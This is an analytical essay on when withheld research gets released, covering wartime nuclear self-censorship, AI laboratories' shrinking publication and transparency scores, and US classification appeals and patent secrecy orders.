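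Sometimes publishing and withholding research each increase a different risk. Publishing the H5N1 bird flu experiments could help someone build a dangerous virus, while withholding them could keep the people who monitor wild strains from learning which mutations to look for.

### The nuclear physicists' self-censorship

The best historical case for withholding as a precaution comes from physics. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct how physicists came to censor their own work on uranium before the United States entered the Second World War.

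Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. When he heard in January 1939 that scientists in Europe had discovered uranium fission, he asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

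By mid-March, experiments at Columbia had shown that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. The physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and then, at Szilard's urging, asked the journal to delay them. Szilard and his friends proposed that laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark do the same. Authors would still submit papers, to establish who had been first, but journals would hold them until printing them was clearly safe. Meanwhile the laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

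Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to withhold its results. It had already published its discovery of the neutrons released in fission, it thought a bomb was a distant prospect, and it feared losing funding for nuclear power if others published first. A mistaken news release also led the French to think that the key facts were already public in America. Columbia then told the journal to print its papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, and scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about uranium. One group had undone a scheme that most of the others had accepted, much as the unilateralist's curse would predict, though the French also had their own interests.

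A second attempt, in 1940, worked much better. In February Szilard held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to delay a thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons. Fermi and Anderson had also found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this result secret, but he agreed when a senior colleague asked. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

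Two Berkeley physicists published a paper in June describing the first step towards making plutonium, and other scientists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee that he chaired. The committee approved the harmless papers and held back the rest. The physicists ran the system themselves because the government had declined to act.

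The carbon figure is the best evidence that their secrecy mattered. Later in 1940 German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

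Ball (2004), in *Out in the open*, is less impressed. He argues that plutonium was an obvious next step after the Berkeley paper, and that Soviet scientists inferred from the sudden silence in American journals that the United States was building a bomb.

The physicists who withheld their papers planned to publish them eventually. Breit told editors that he expected the papers to appear later with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. In the official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth called the arrangement very successful and hoped that at least some of the papers would be published after the war so that their authors got credit. In April 1946 the *Physical Review* printed three papers on plutonium that it had received in early 1941, with a note that their authors had voluntarily withheld them until the end of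 the war.

Several things made this reversal easier than most. The end of the war was an obvious time to reconsider, and the submission dates protected the authors' priority, so they still had something to gain from publishing. By 1946 there was also less to protect, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki had shown what plutonium could do. Perhaps most importantly, the censors disliked censorship, unlike the officials in Moynihan's account. Fermi had fought it from the start, and even Szilard later argued for open publication.

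### Secrets that should last

Withholding information permanently may be right when the harm it could do does not fade with time. Instructions for making smallpox resistant to vaccines, for example, would stay dangerous until someone had another defence, whereas the ability to read an enemy's code loses its value once the enemy changes codes.

The nearest published example is an Australian experiment from 2001. Researchers trying to control mouse populations added a gene to the mousepox virus and found that the modified virus killed vaccinated mice, which raised the worry that the same change might let smallpox escape its vaccine. Some experts think publication was useful because it prompted work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues suggest that disclosure may need stronger justification here than in the botulinum case, because the worst outcome would threaten civilisation.

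Information can also become more dangerous over time. Bostrom pointed out in 2011 that the genomes of smallpox and the 1918 flu were already public while machines for making DNA were steadily improving. A published genome becomes more of a threat once people can build a virus from it, and by then nobody can withdraw it. If such a genome were still secret, an honest reviewer who reconsidered the decision every year might find a better reason to keep it secret each time.

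Suppose that the harm in the worked example is 5,000 instead of 50, and that the holder's review wrongly clears 2% of harmful results. Releasing everything the review clears would bring an expected benefit of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.02 × 5,000 = 10, so the holder should release nothing, even though nine in ten of the withheld results are harmless. If the review wrongly cleared only 1%, the expected loss would fall to 5 and release would be worthwhile again. Better reviews can therefore justify more openness even when the danger stays the same.

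The weak point is that the figure of 5,000 in practice comes from the holder. Anyone can justify permanent secrecy by naming a large enough harm, and Bostrom himself warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. A holder can also be sincere and wrong, as the botulinum researchers were about the antitoxins. Other laboratories found that mistake because they got samples. A holder who never plans to publish therefore needs outside checks more than one who is only waiting, because no later publication will expose the error.

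## The view that competition, not caution, keeps AI research closed

The first two explanations mostly concern results withheld because they might do harm. The third is that AI laboratories stopped publishing mainly because their results became valuable. If so, evidence that a result is safe won't get it published, because danger wasn't the main reason for keeping it secret.

Suppose a laboratory gains b from publishing a result, mostly in reputation and recruits. It loses c when rivals use the result, and it expects to bear a cost of d from misuse. It publishes only if

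b > c + d

In an invented example, a laboratory rates the benefit of publishing a result at 2, the competitive loss at 6 and the danger at 3. It withholds the result because the benefit is less than the loss and danger combined. If a study then finds the result harmless, the danger falls to 0, but the laboratory still withholds the result because the competitive loss exceeds the benefit. It publishes only once rivals have caught up enough to bring that loss below 2, which takes two years if the loss halves every year. If rivals catch up completely but the danger stays at 3, the danger alone is enough to keep the result secret. A laboratory with both motives may therefore need both to weaken before it publishes.

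Publishing can also hurt rivals, which makes c negative. In October 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed his board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do so before Stability, a rival developer, or anyone else did. He thought the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded." The email became public in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) posted an extract. Competition may therefore lead a laboratory to release some models and withhold others.

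### How the laboratories came to publish less

Semafor reported in February 2024 that, for about a decade, technology companies had recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. At least one of OpenAI's founders also saw openness as a way to recruit. During a dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI (2024) published a 2016 email in which Ilya Sutskever, later its chief scientist, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. VentureBeat printed a longer extract, in which Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes."

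OpenAI was publishing most of its research when it adopted its charter in 2018, but it expected to publish less in the future because of "safety and security concerns." It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The charter discusses competition, but as a danger, because a race in the late stages of building powerful AI might leave no time for precautions.

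Five years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave both reasons, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4 for leaving out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method. Sutskever then told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment." Two days later, another Fortune article (2023) quoted him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side."

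This is unusually direct evidence, since outsiders usually have to guess at a laboratory's motives, but it is one person's account of one decision. His "not yet" also suggests that he expected safety to matter more later. OpenAI planned to show further details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. That could have led OpenAI to reconsider, but it set no date for doing so and kept the final say.

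According to Semafor, ChatGPT's success set off a race to sell AI products, and the top companies began asking employees to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had toughened its internal review and was holding some "strategic" papers on generative AI for up to six months so that competitors could not benefit from them. The chief executive of the start-up Iris.ai warned in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that the new rules would slow the whole field.

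ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, including ones that contained sensitive information about its Gemini models or compared Gemini unfavourably with its competitors. There is no obvious safety reason to suppress an unfavourable comparison. DeepMind also stopped some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems. The scientists said it did not want to seem hostile, though a cautious laboratory might do the same to avoid helping attackers.

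DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. The six-month embargo is at least easy to reverse, because a paper comes out when it ends without anyone having to argue for release, whereas the papers DeepMind blocked outright have no release date.

Meta was the best-known American publisher of open weights, with its Llama models, before it turned to closed models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. Six weeks later, Meta released the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

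Meta said it had given Muse Spark Open extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of its internal risk framework (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). It is withholding a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, for reasons of security and performance, according to its AI chief, Alexandr Wang (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta has therefore only partly reversed its policy.

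Developers can also hide a model's reasoning from users, meaning the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. Rivals could use this text to train their own models, and it may also contain material that the developer's safeguards would keep out of the final answer. An outsider can't tell from the omission alone which of these risks worried the developer.

### What the transparency index measures

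The most systematic evidence on company openness comes from an index that academic researchers have published three times since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. One new indicator is whether users can see a model's intermediate reasoning.

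| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Part of the fall in the average comes from changes in the index. The researchers replaced many indicators and set a higher bar for others. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. Without those companies, the 2025 average would be about 49, and the fall would be roughly half as large.

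Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers compiled the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from new information that companies disclosed in such reports, so some of the later decline may reflect less effort by companies rather than new secrecy.

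Some companies did withdraw information, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI lost 14 points and was one of six companies, including Google and Amazon, that scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. OpenAI had left out the same kind of detail for GPT-4.

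The scores are evidence against caution as a general explanation. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, although a figure for water consumption would probably be of little use to a criminal. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta scored 32, 26 and 31 even though all three had published the weights of their flagship models. Fear of misuse is unlikely to be a company's main reason for not naming its data sources when it has already released the model itself.

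But the scores don't show that competition is the reason. Companies also have legal reasons to say little about training data, since authors and publishers have been suing over it. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A company worried about lawsuits might stay silent even after its rivals had caught up and a review had found no danger.

Competition also doesn't explain the differences between companies. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all have rivals, yet their transparency scores averaged 78. All three sell mainly to businesses, which perhaps ask more questions about what they buy. Wan and colleagues concluded that a company's score mostly reflects how much it cares about transparency, rather than pressures on the whole industry. But they did not expect market forces to improve disclosure on several of the most opaque topics.

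### The laboratories' reply

Laboratories can answer that they still publish plenty of research, including work on safety. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, about one in eight. But no one can tell from counts of published papers what laboratories held back.

Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. Companies also publish some safety documents late. On 2 April 2025 Google told Fortune (2025) that a report with safety information on Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming", but it had still not published the report a week later. OpenAI had published the safety report for its Deep Research model weeks after launch. Haste may explain these delays better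 than secrecy does, but competition could still be the cause, since competing companies have a reason to launch before their safety reports are ready.

The laboratories also argue that some details would help attackers. This is convincing for some of what the index covers. One indicator is whether a company discloses its measures against theft of its model, and a company has good reason to be vague about those. The argument is harder to judge for training methods, because competition and caution both favour keeping them secret. A published method could help a commercial rival, or help a hostile government build a comparable model.

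### Whether departures push laboratories to reopen

If openness helps with recruitment, as Sutskever thought in 2016, a laboratory that keeps its research secret should lose some of its researchers. One scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some left DeepMind because of the new rules.

Data from August 2026 appear to support this. The data company Zeki followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with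 the stricter publication rules.

The coincidence is weak evidence of a cause. Five current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the recent departures, including rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Zeki also relied on public information, which may miss some staff.

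Of the researchers who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic had scored above Google in the 2025 transparency index, but Meta and OpenAI had scored below Google. The index doesn't measure freedom to publish papers, so this comparison is rough, but people who left mainly to publish would probably not have gone to Meta and OpenAI in such numbers.

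Departures can push a laboratory to reopen its research only if researchers have somewhere more open to go. If every leading company tightens its rules at about the same time, none of them loses many researchers. Nolan does not mention DeepMind loosening its rules.

### Telling the two motives apart

A cautious laboratory should publish when the risk turns out to be low, and one protecting its lead should publish when rivals catch up. The two motives should therefore lead to different decisions only when one of these has happened without the other.

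| | Rivals are behind | Rivals have caught up |
|---|---|---|
| Risk proves low | Caution predicts release, competition predicts secrecy | Both predict release |
| Risk stays high | Both predict secrecy | Caution predicts secrecy, competition predicts release |

Even these cases can be ambiguous. If rivals catch up by publishing an equally capable model, releasing another one adds less danger than before, so a cautious laboratory might also release its own. The bottom right cell clearly distinguishes competition from caution only when rivals have caught up in private.

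Either caution or competition could explain why Meta released Muse Spark Open in October. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), without that model and another new American one, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta therefore had little lead to protect among open models, and people who wanted to misuse one already had many to choose from. Meta may have released the model mainly because of its safety test results, or to regain its position. Both explanations also fit its decision to keep Muse Wonder closed.

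In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) called OpenAI's nervousness about releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry" and promised to relax constraints as evidence came in. But that promise concerns how people may use OpenAI's products, and the principles do not mention publishing research. OpenAI did release open-weight models in August 2025, but *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) described the company as "keeping its most valuable IP under wraps".

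This fits the competitive explanation, but it is not a clean test. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but that is little evidence of how dangerous a model built years later would be. Laboratories also keep replacing their models, and each new model brings its own risks and commercial value, so a company can stay closed indefinitely without keeping any one secret for long.

GPT-4 may eventually provide a better test. Newer models far outperform it, so its size and training method are now of little use to a rival and probably not much use to an attacker. If OpenAI never publishes them, neglect would explain that better than competition or caution.

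DeepMind's rules are the clearest evidence that competition keeps research closed. According to the Financial Times, DeepMind introduced the embargo to deny rivals the benefit of its research. It also reportedly suppressed unfavourable comparisons that threatened Gemini's reputation rather than the public. Sutskever's account of GPT-4 is nearly as clear. The evidence is weaker for decisions about weights, because more dangerous models also tend to be more commercially valuable.

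It would be good evidence that caution motivates secrecy if a laboratory published a valuable method while still ahead of its competitors, because tests had shown the method to be safe. None of these decisions by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta fits that description.

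## Are government secrets released when someone reviews them?

AI companies publish almost nothing about how many results they hold back or for how long. The US government has reported figures on its own secrets for decades, so those figures are the best test of the prediction that secrets last longer when nobody is forced to re-examine them.

The figures mostly fit that prediction, but they also show that a review can be a formality. An appeals panel with members from several agencies has released at least part of most documents it has reviewed, while agencies that renew their own patent secrecy orders every year have released almost nothing.

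### How one decision makes many documents secret

An official makes an original classification decision by judging that releasing some information could damage national security. Nineteen agencies had given this power to only 1,661 officials, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The office is part of the National Archives and oversees the classification system.

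Derivative classification is much more common. It happens when staff mark a new document as secret because it draws on something already classified. They follow the markings on their source or a classification guide rather than reassessing the danger. In the guide, an agency lists what is secret, at what level and for how long.

If a classification guide from 2010 lists a radar's range as secret, an analyst writing in 2026 will classify any report that mentions the range, even if the manufacturer now prints it in a brochure. Analysts will keep classifying such reports until someone changes the guide.

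Agencies have often gone years without updating their classification guides. In its report for fiscal year 2008, sent to the president on 12 January 2009, the oversight office found that in the previous five years agencies had not updated 67% of the guides they were using. The Federation of American Scientists' *Basic Failures Abound in Classification Program* concluded that agencies were imposing outdated restrictions on new information. The 67% figure is nearly eighteen years old, and because an old guide can still be right, it is better evidence of missing reviews than of needless secrecy.

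The report for fiscal year 2024, published in August 2025, reviewed nine guides from three agencies and found faults in eight. One did not properly specify when information should be declassified, and three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the reader's judgment. At one agency with a satisfactory guide, none of the employees inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed. None of the four officials there who could classify information had decided to classify or declassify anything in nearly 15 years.

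### Measuring classification creep

Measuring classification creep directly requires reading a sample of secret documents and judging whether each one needs its marking. The oversight office's inspectors did something close to this in fiscal year 2008, when they examined more than 1,000 documents and questioned the classification of over 25% of them. That is a sign of too much secrecy, but one year's figure cannot show whether secrecy was spreading.

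That figure is not comparable to the 34% of documents in which inspectors found errors in fiscal year 2024. They looked at only 161 documents, and the most common error was a missing list of sources, which has no bearing on whether the contents should be secret.

A fall in original classification decisions doesn't necessarily mean that agencies are classifying less, because one original decision, once written into a guide, can lead to thousands of derivative ones. Agencies reported 258,633 original decisions in 2005 and 53,425 in 2015, a fall of 79%. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026, gives the last government-wide totals, which are for fiscal year 2017. Agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones that year, or about 840 derivative for each original.

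Those totals are less precise than they look, because agencies sampled their documents and extrapolated, usually without a statistician. In 2016 the State Department's inspector general found that the department's count left out classified documents created in the Office of the Secretary. The oversight office's acting director, William Cira, told the Federation of American Scientists that an actual count was not feasible, but that agencies had used the same method for a very long time.

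The errors probably changed from year to year as staff moved much of their work to email and other electronic systems, so even the trend is unreliable. In fiscal year 2024, inspectors visited an agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents and found that most were replies to emails or forwarded copies. The oversight office stopped publishing government-wide totals after 2017 because the data were so poor. The earlier fall is therefore weak evidence against creep in original decisions, and we can learn little from the counts about derivative ones.

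### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

Presidents set most classification rules by executive order. Nuclear weapons information is the main exception, because Congress put it under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material they need, and using that material to produce energy.

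Information that fits this definition is secret as soon as it exists, even if no official has ever seen it. People often call it "born secret". It leaves the category only if the government decides that publishing it would not pose an undue risk to defence and security.

Restricted Data doesn't go through the first step of ordinary classification. To classify a diplomatic cable, someone must decide at least once that releasing it could do damage, or rely on somebody else's decision. With Restricted Data, the first decision anyone makes may be whether to release it. The Act requires the government to review the category continuously, but if officials don't, the information stays secret.

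Restricted Data also can't have a meaningful release rate, because officials can count the documents they have marked but not all the information that fits the definition.

### The appeals panel

Members of the public can ask an agency to review a particular classified document. If the agency refuses, or takes too long to answer, they can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which a presidential order created in 1995. The panel's members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the president's national security staff. The CIA can vote on cases about its own information.

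The institutions represented on the panel are mostly the same ones that create secrets, but the panel decides by majority vote, so an agency that wants to keep its document secret can lose. Only the president can overturn the panel's decisions.

The panel had reviewed more than 2,400 documents by the end of fiscal year 2015, according to Unredacted. It released additional material from more than 1,800 of them, or about 75%, including 694 in full. In one early case, in 1998, it released all of a September 1964 memo to President Lyndon Johnson about who could authorise the use of nuclear weapons in an emergency. Defence agencies had refused to release the substance of the memo.

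The panel's high release rate suggests that many documents stayed secret because nobody had looked at them properly. If agencies regularly reviewed their old secrets by the panel's standards, the panel would find little left to release. But many of these documents did get some review, since an agency had refused a request to release them. The reviewers' incentives may have been the problem in those cases, because officials face more blame for releasing too much than for withholding too much. The panel's figures can't show how many documents stayed secret because they weren't reviewed and how many because the review was biased.

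Appeal results are also a poor guide to government secrets as a whole, because requesters choose which cases to appeal. Suppose agencies hold 10,000 old documents, of which 1,000 could safely be released. Historians who know the subject appeal 100 that they have good reason to think are harmless, and the panel releases 75. If they had picked 100 at random, only about 10 would have been safe to release.

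The people who appeal are specialists. Three people filed 820 of the 1,195 pending appeals in a log from fiscal year 2024, according to an analysis in LLRX, an online journal for legal researchers. They were a retired Air Force officer who writes history, a historian at the National Security Archive and an author. Most journalists can't wait long enough to use the process.

Selection can also work in the other direction, because an agency answering a request will often release what it considers harmless and leave the panel with the more contested material. It is hard to know which effect is larger. The inspection in fiscal year 2008 may be a better guide to ordinary documents, since inspectors rather than historians chose the sample, and they had doubts about a quarter of it rather than three-quarters. But they were checking whether agencies had applied the rules correctly, not whether old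 secrets were still dangerous.

A random sample of old documents that nobody had requested would be a much better test. If the panel released most of those too, that would be strong evidence of entrenchment.

### A backlog of more than 1,200 appeals

The panel still releases most of the documents it reviews, but it reviews very few. In fiscal year 2024 it decided 14 appeals covering 33 documents. It released 20 in full and 6 in part, and kept 7 secret. The documents it released in full were mostly short and made up only 140 of the 436 pages.

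About 1,200 appeals were still waiting. The panel decided 14 that year, and staff closed another 44 because they were invalid or the requester had withdrawn them. With 34 new appeals coming in, the backlog would shrink by 24 a year at that pace and disappear in about 50 years. If the panel had to decide every waiting appeal, it would need more than 85 years, even if nobody filed another.

Appellants can wait a long time. One of the 14 cases has a case number from 2014 and concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961. The government had classified those documents in full, and the panel released all of them.

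In August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) again put the panel's backlog at more than 1,200 appeals. Over half were in the backlog because an agency had missed a deadline, and many had never received a first decision. For those documents, the backlog is evidence of neglect, whatever the panel eventually decides.

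New rules in the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026) let the panel send such cases back. An agency that failed to answer a request within a year gets one more year, and one that failed to decide an internal appeal within 180 days gets another 180 days. This may clear cases faster, but it returns them to agencies that have already missed a deadline.

Another new rule, which could matter more, requires agencies to update their classification guides when the panel declassifies something. The executive order says only that agencies "shall consider" the panel's decisions, and Unredacted found little sign that the CIA or the Defense Department had changed their habits in response. Agencies have had less than four months to comply with the new rule, but if they do, a single appeal could stop them from classifying the same information again in thousands of new documents.

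Most of the demand for review still comes from outside the agencies. In fiscal year 2024, agencies reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff working mainly on declassification. Of these, 659 handled freedom-of-information requests, requests for declassification review or the panel's cases. Another 390 worked on automatic declassification, which applies to records of a certain age, and only 45 worked on systematic review.

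### Patent secrecy orders since 1951

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office checks applications against a list of sensitive subjects and sends possible matches to a defence or other agency. If the head of that agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must impose a secrecy order, according to its notice in the Federal Register. The 1971 list included inflatable boats and solar generators, and the government has blacked out almost everything in the later versions it has released.

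An inventor can ask for a secrecy order to be lifted and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. But inventors may not know what made their work sensitive, so Nestor considers these challenges unlikely to succeed.

Congress passed the Act partly to keep secrecy from ending on its own. The United States was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan, and peace would have automatically released the inventions still under wartime orders. The Act instead created the renewable one-year orders still used today.

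Agencies renew nearly all secrecy orders. FAS lists 81 rescissions from fiscal year 2020 to 2024. An average of about 6,000 orders were in effect at the start of each year, so agencies rescinded 0.27% of them a year. If that rate never changed, an order would last about 370 years on average.

The results were quite different in other years. The table uses totals the Federation of American Scientists published for 2006 and, in later reports, for 2009, 2013, 2016, 2017 and 2018.

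| Fiscal year | Orders at start of year | Rescinded | Release rate | Implied average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4,915 | 81 | 1.65% | 61 years |
| 2009 | 5,023 | 45 | 0.90% | 112 years |
| 2013 | 5,327 | 21 | 0.39% | 254 years |
| 2016 | 5,579 | 20 | 0.36% | 279 years |
| 2017 | 5,680 | 28 | 0.49% | 203 years |
| 2018 | 5,784 | 77 | 1.33% | 75 years |
| 2020–24, yearly average | 5,996 | 16 | 0.27% | 370 years |

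Agencies rescinded almost as many orders in 2018 alone as in the five years from 2020 to 2024. Adding 2018 to those five years raises the average annual rescission rate to 0.44% and cuts the implied life of an order to about 226 years. The rate was low in all six years, but the implied life depends heavily on which years one includes.

Orders ended at a higher rate in the 1990s. The number in effect fell from 5,909 in 1993 to 5,540 in 1994, so at least 369 orders, more than 6% of the total, ended in a year. At that pace the average order would last 16 years at most. The total had fallen to 4,915 by 2005, though it may not have fallen every year. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 may have made agencies more willing to end orders, but the totals don't include their reasons.

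Officials lifted 77 secrecy orders in 2018, 8 in 2020 and none in 2021. If they were lifting each order as the danger faded, the numbers would probably be steadier, though the pandemic may account for some of the drop. It looks to me as if officials occasionally lift many orders at once rather than really reviewing each one every year, but this evidence is only suggestive.

Most new orders also don't cover formally classified inventions. The government imposed 674 orders from 2020 to 2024. The Defense Department issued 355 of them under its export-control category and only 103 under its main category for classified inventions. That makes it harder to believe that nearly every order deserves renewal because the invention is exceptionally dangerous.

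Outside pressure may have ended at least one secrecy order. Breaking Silence's *The Patent That Disappeared* (2026) describes the case of Budimir and Desanka Damnjanović, who designed a fluid spray to blind heat-seeking missiles. The government imposed the order in January 2009, and the Air Force was still renewing it in November 2013. The couple sued in May 2014. The government then lifted the order, and they received their patent in January 2015. Their lawyer says the government argued that the case was moot because the order had been lifted.

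Few owners of inventions under secrecy orders have such a strong reason to challenge them. Only 76 of the 674 new orders applied to private inventors. The rest covered inventions in which the government had an interest, and people who work for the government or sell to it have less to gain from a lawsuit against it.

### The mass release of 1945

The government has released secret inventions quickly before. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the patent secrecy orders of the Second World War. The patent office imposed about 11,200 of them, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. At the programme's height, it ordered secrecy for more than half of new applications in the most heavily affected fields.

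Wartime secrecy orders had no expiry date, and they were easier to impose than to lift. Technical staff from four agencies reviewed applications, and any one agency could have an invention made secret. All four had to agree to lift an order, which took between two and six months. An official at the time described a "natural tendency" to play safe and leave orders in place. The records of one agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, list 4,837 orders but note only 311 rescissions.

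On 30 August 1945, with the war nearly over, a new patent commissioner called the agencies together, and they agreed that secrecy orders would now end by default. The agencies had 90 days to list the inventions they wanted to keep secret, and all other orders would end on 30 November. By the end of the year the government had lifted about 93% of the orders. Fewer than 800 remained, most of them on nuclear energy.

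Besides the new default, victory was probably a reason too, since many of the secrets were less dangerous once they could no longer help Germany or Japan. In 1944, the War Production Board started reviewing the 1,700 applications it had recommended for secrecy, and nearly all of those orders had been lifted by September 1945. That suggests a serious review could release inventions without a general order, although the end of the war may have helped there too.

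Still, no general order lifted secrecy at the end of the Cold War, and the number of secrecy orders fell by only 17% between 1993 and 2005. Some of the difference from 1945 may reflect the kinds of inventions involved, and new orders partly offset the ones that ended. But in 1945 agencies had to act to keep an invention secret, so the effort of reviewing thousands of files favoured release.

Some wartime secrets lasted anyway. Two applications on cryptographic inventions stayed secret until the patent office granted them in 2000.

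### What the wartime orders cost, and whether they worked

Gross used agency archives to identify 8,475 applications with secrecy orders, about three-quarters of the total, and matched them to patents granted by 1979. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents the 1945 release did not cover. He compared these applications with about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but decided not to restrict.

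Gross compared companies' patenting before and after the war by the share of their wartime applications that had become secret. Companies with a higher share were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. It was concentrated among smaller companies and those without OSRD research contracts. The companies that stopped patenting may have stopped inventing in those fields, or kept their inventions as trade secrets. Gross thinks the first is more likely, because larger companies would have found it easier than smaller ones to switch to trade secrets.

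He also looked for effects on later inventors by comparing secret patents with open ones from the same field and year, and checking how the gap changed with the length of secrecy. He couldn't rely on the comparison alone, because officials had picked more important inventions to restrict. Because of the mass release, an invention from 1940 could be secret for five years, while one from 1945 was secret for only a few months.

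Longer secrecy meant fewer later inventions that built on the original. Among companies without OSRD contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940, relative to open patents of the same age. Gross found no such pattern when companies cited their own patents, which they already knew about, or among OSRD contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with each other. Both results support the idea that missing information caused the difference in citations.

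The secrecy orders also delayed products. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the chemical company, for new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. In 1944 and 1946, almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared, compared with about 10% of those from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

The secrecy also seems to have worked. Gross took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and traced their use in other patents and in books scanned by Google. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from open ones. Then use of the words from secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher for at least a decade. This is good evidence that the technology stayed out of public view until the government released it, though other wartime secrecy rules must have helped, and the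 word counts can't show what enemy spies learned.

The jump also shows that people used the inventions once they were released. The gap in citations was largest for patents filed three or four years after the original and diminished for later ones, so inventors eventually caught up. The companies that had left a field were slower to return, and many still had not done so fifteen years after the mass release.

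## What became of the bird flu publication dispute and the research pauses

A general order ended wartime patent secrecy for thousands of inventions at once. The H5N1 bird flu dispute concerned two scientific papers and ended after a committee reviewed them a second time.

In the dispute, scientists, journals and officials had to decide whether to publish two finished papers and whether research of that kind should continue. Both papers were in print within about six months, but the US government was still rewriting its policy on such research nearly fifteen years later.

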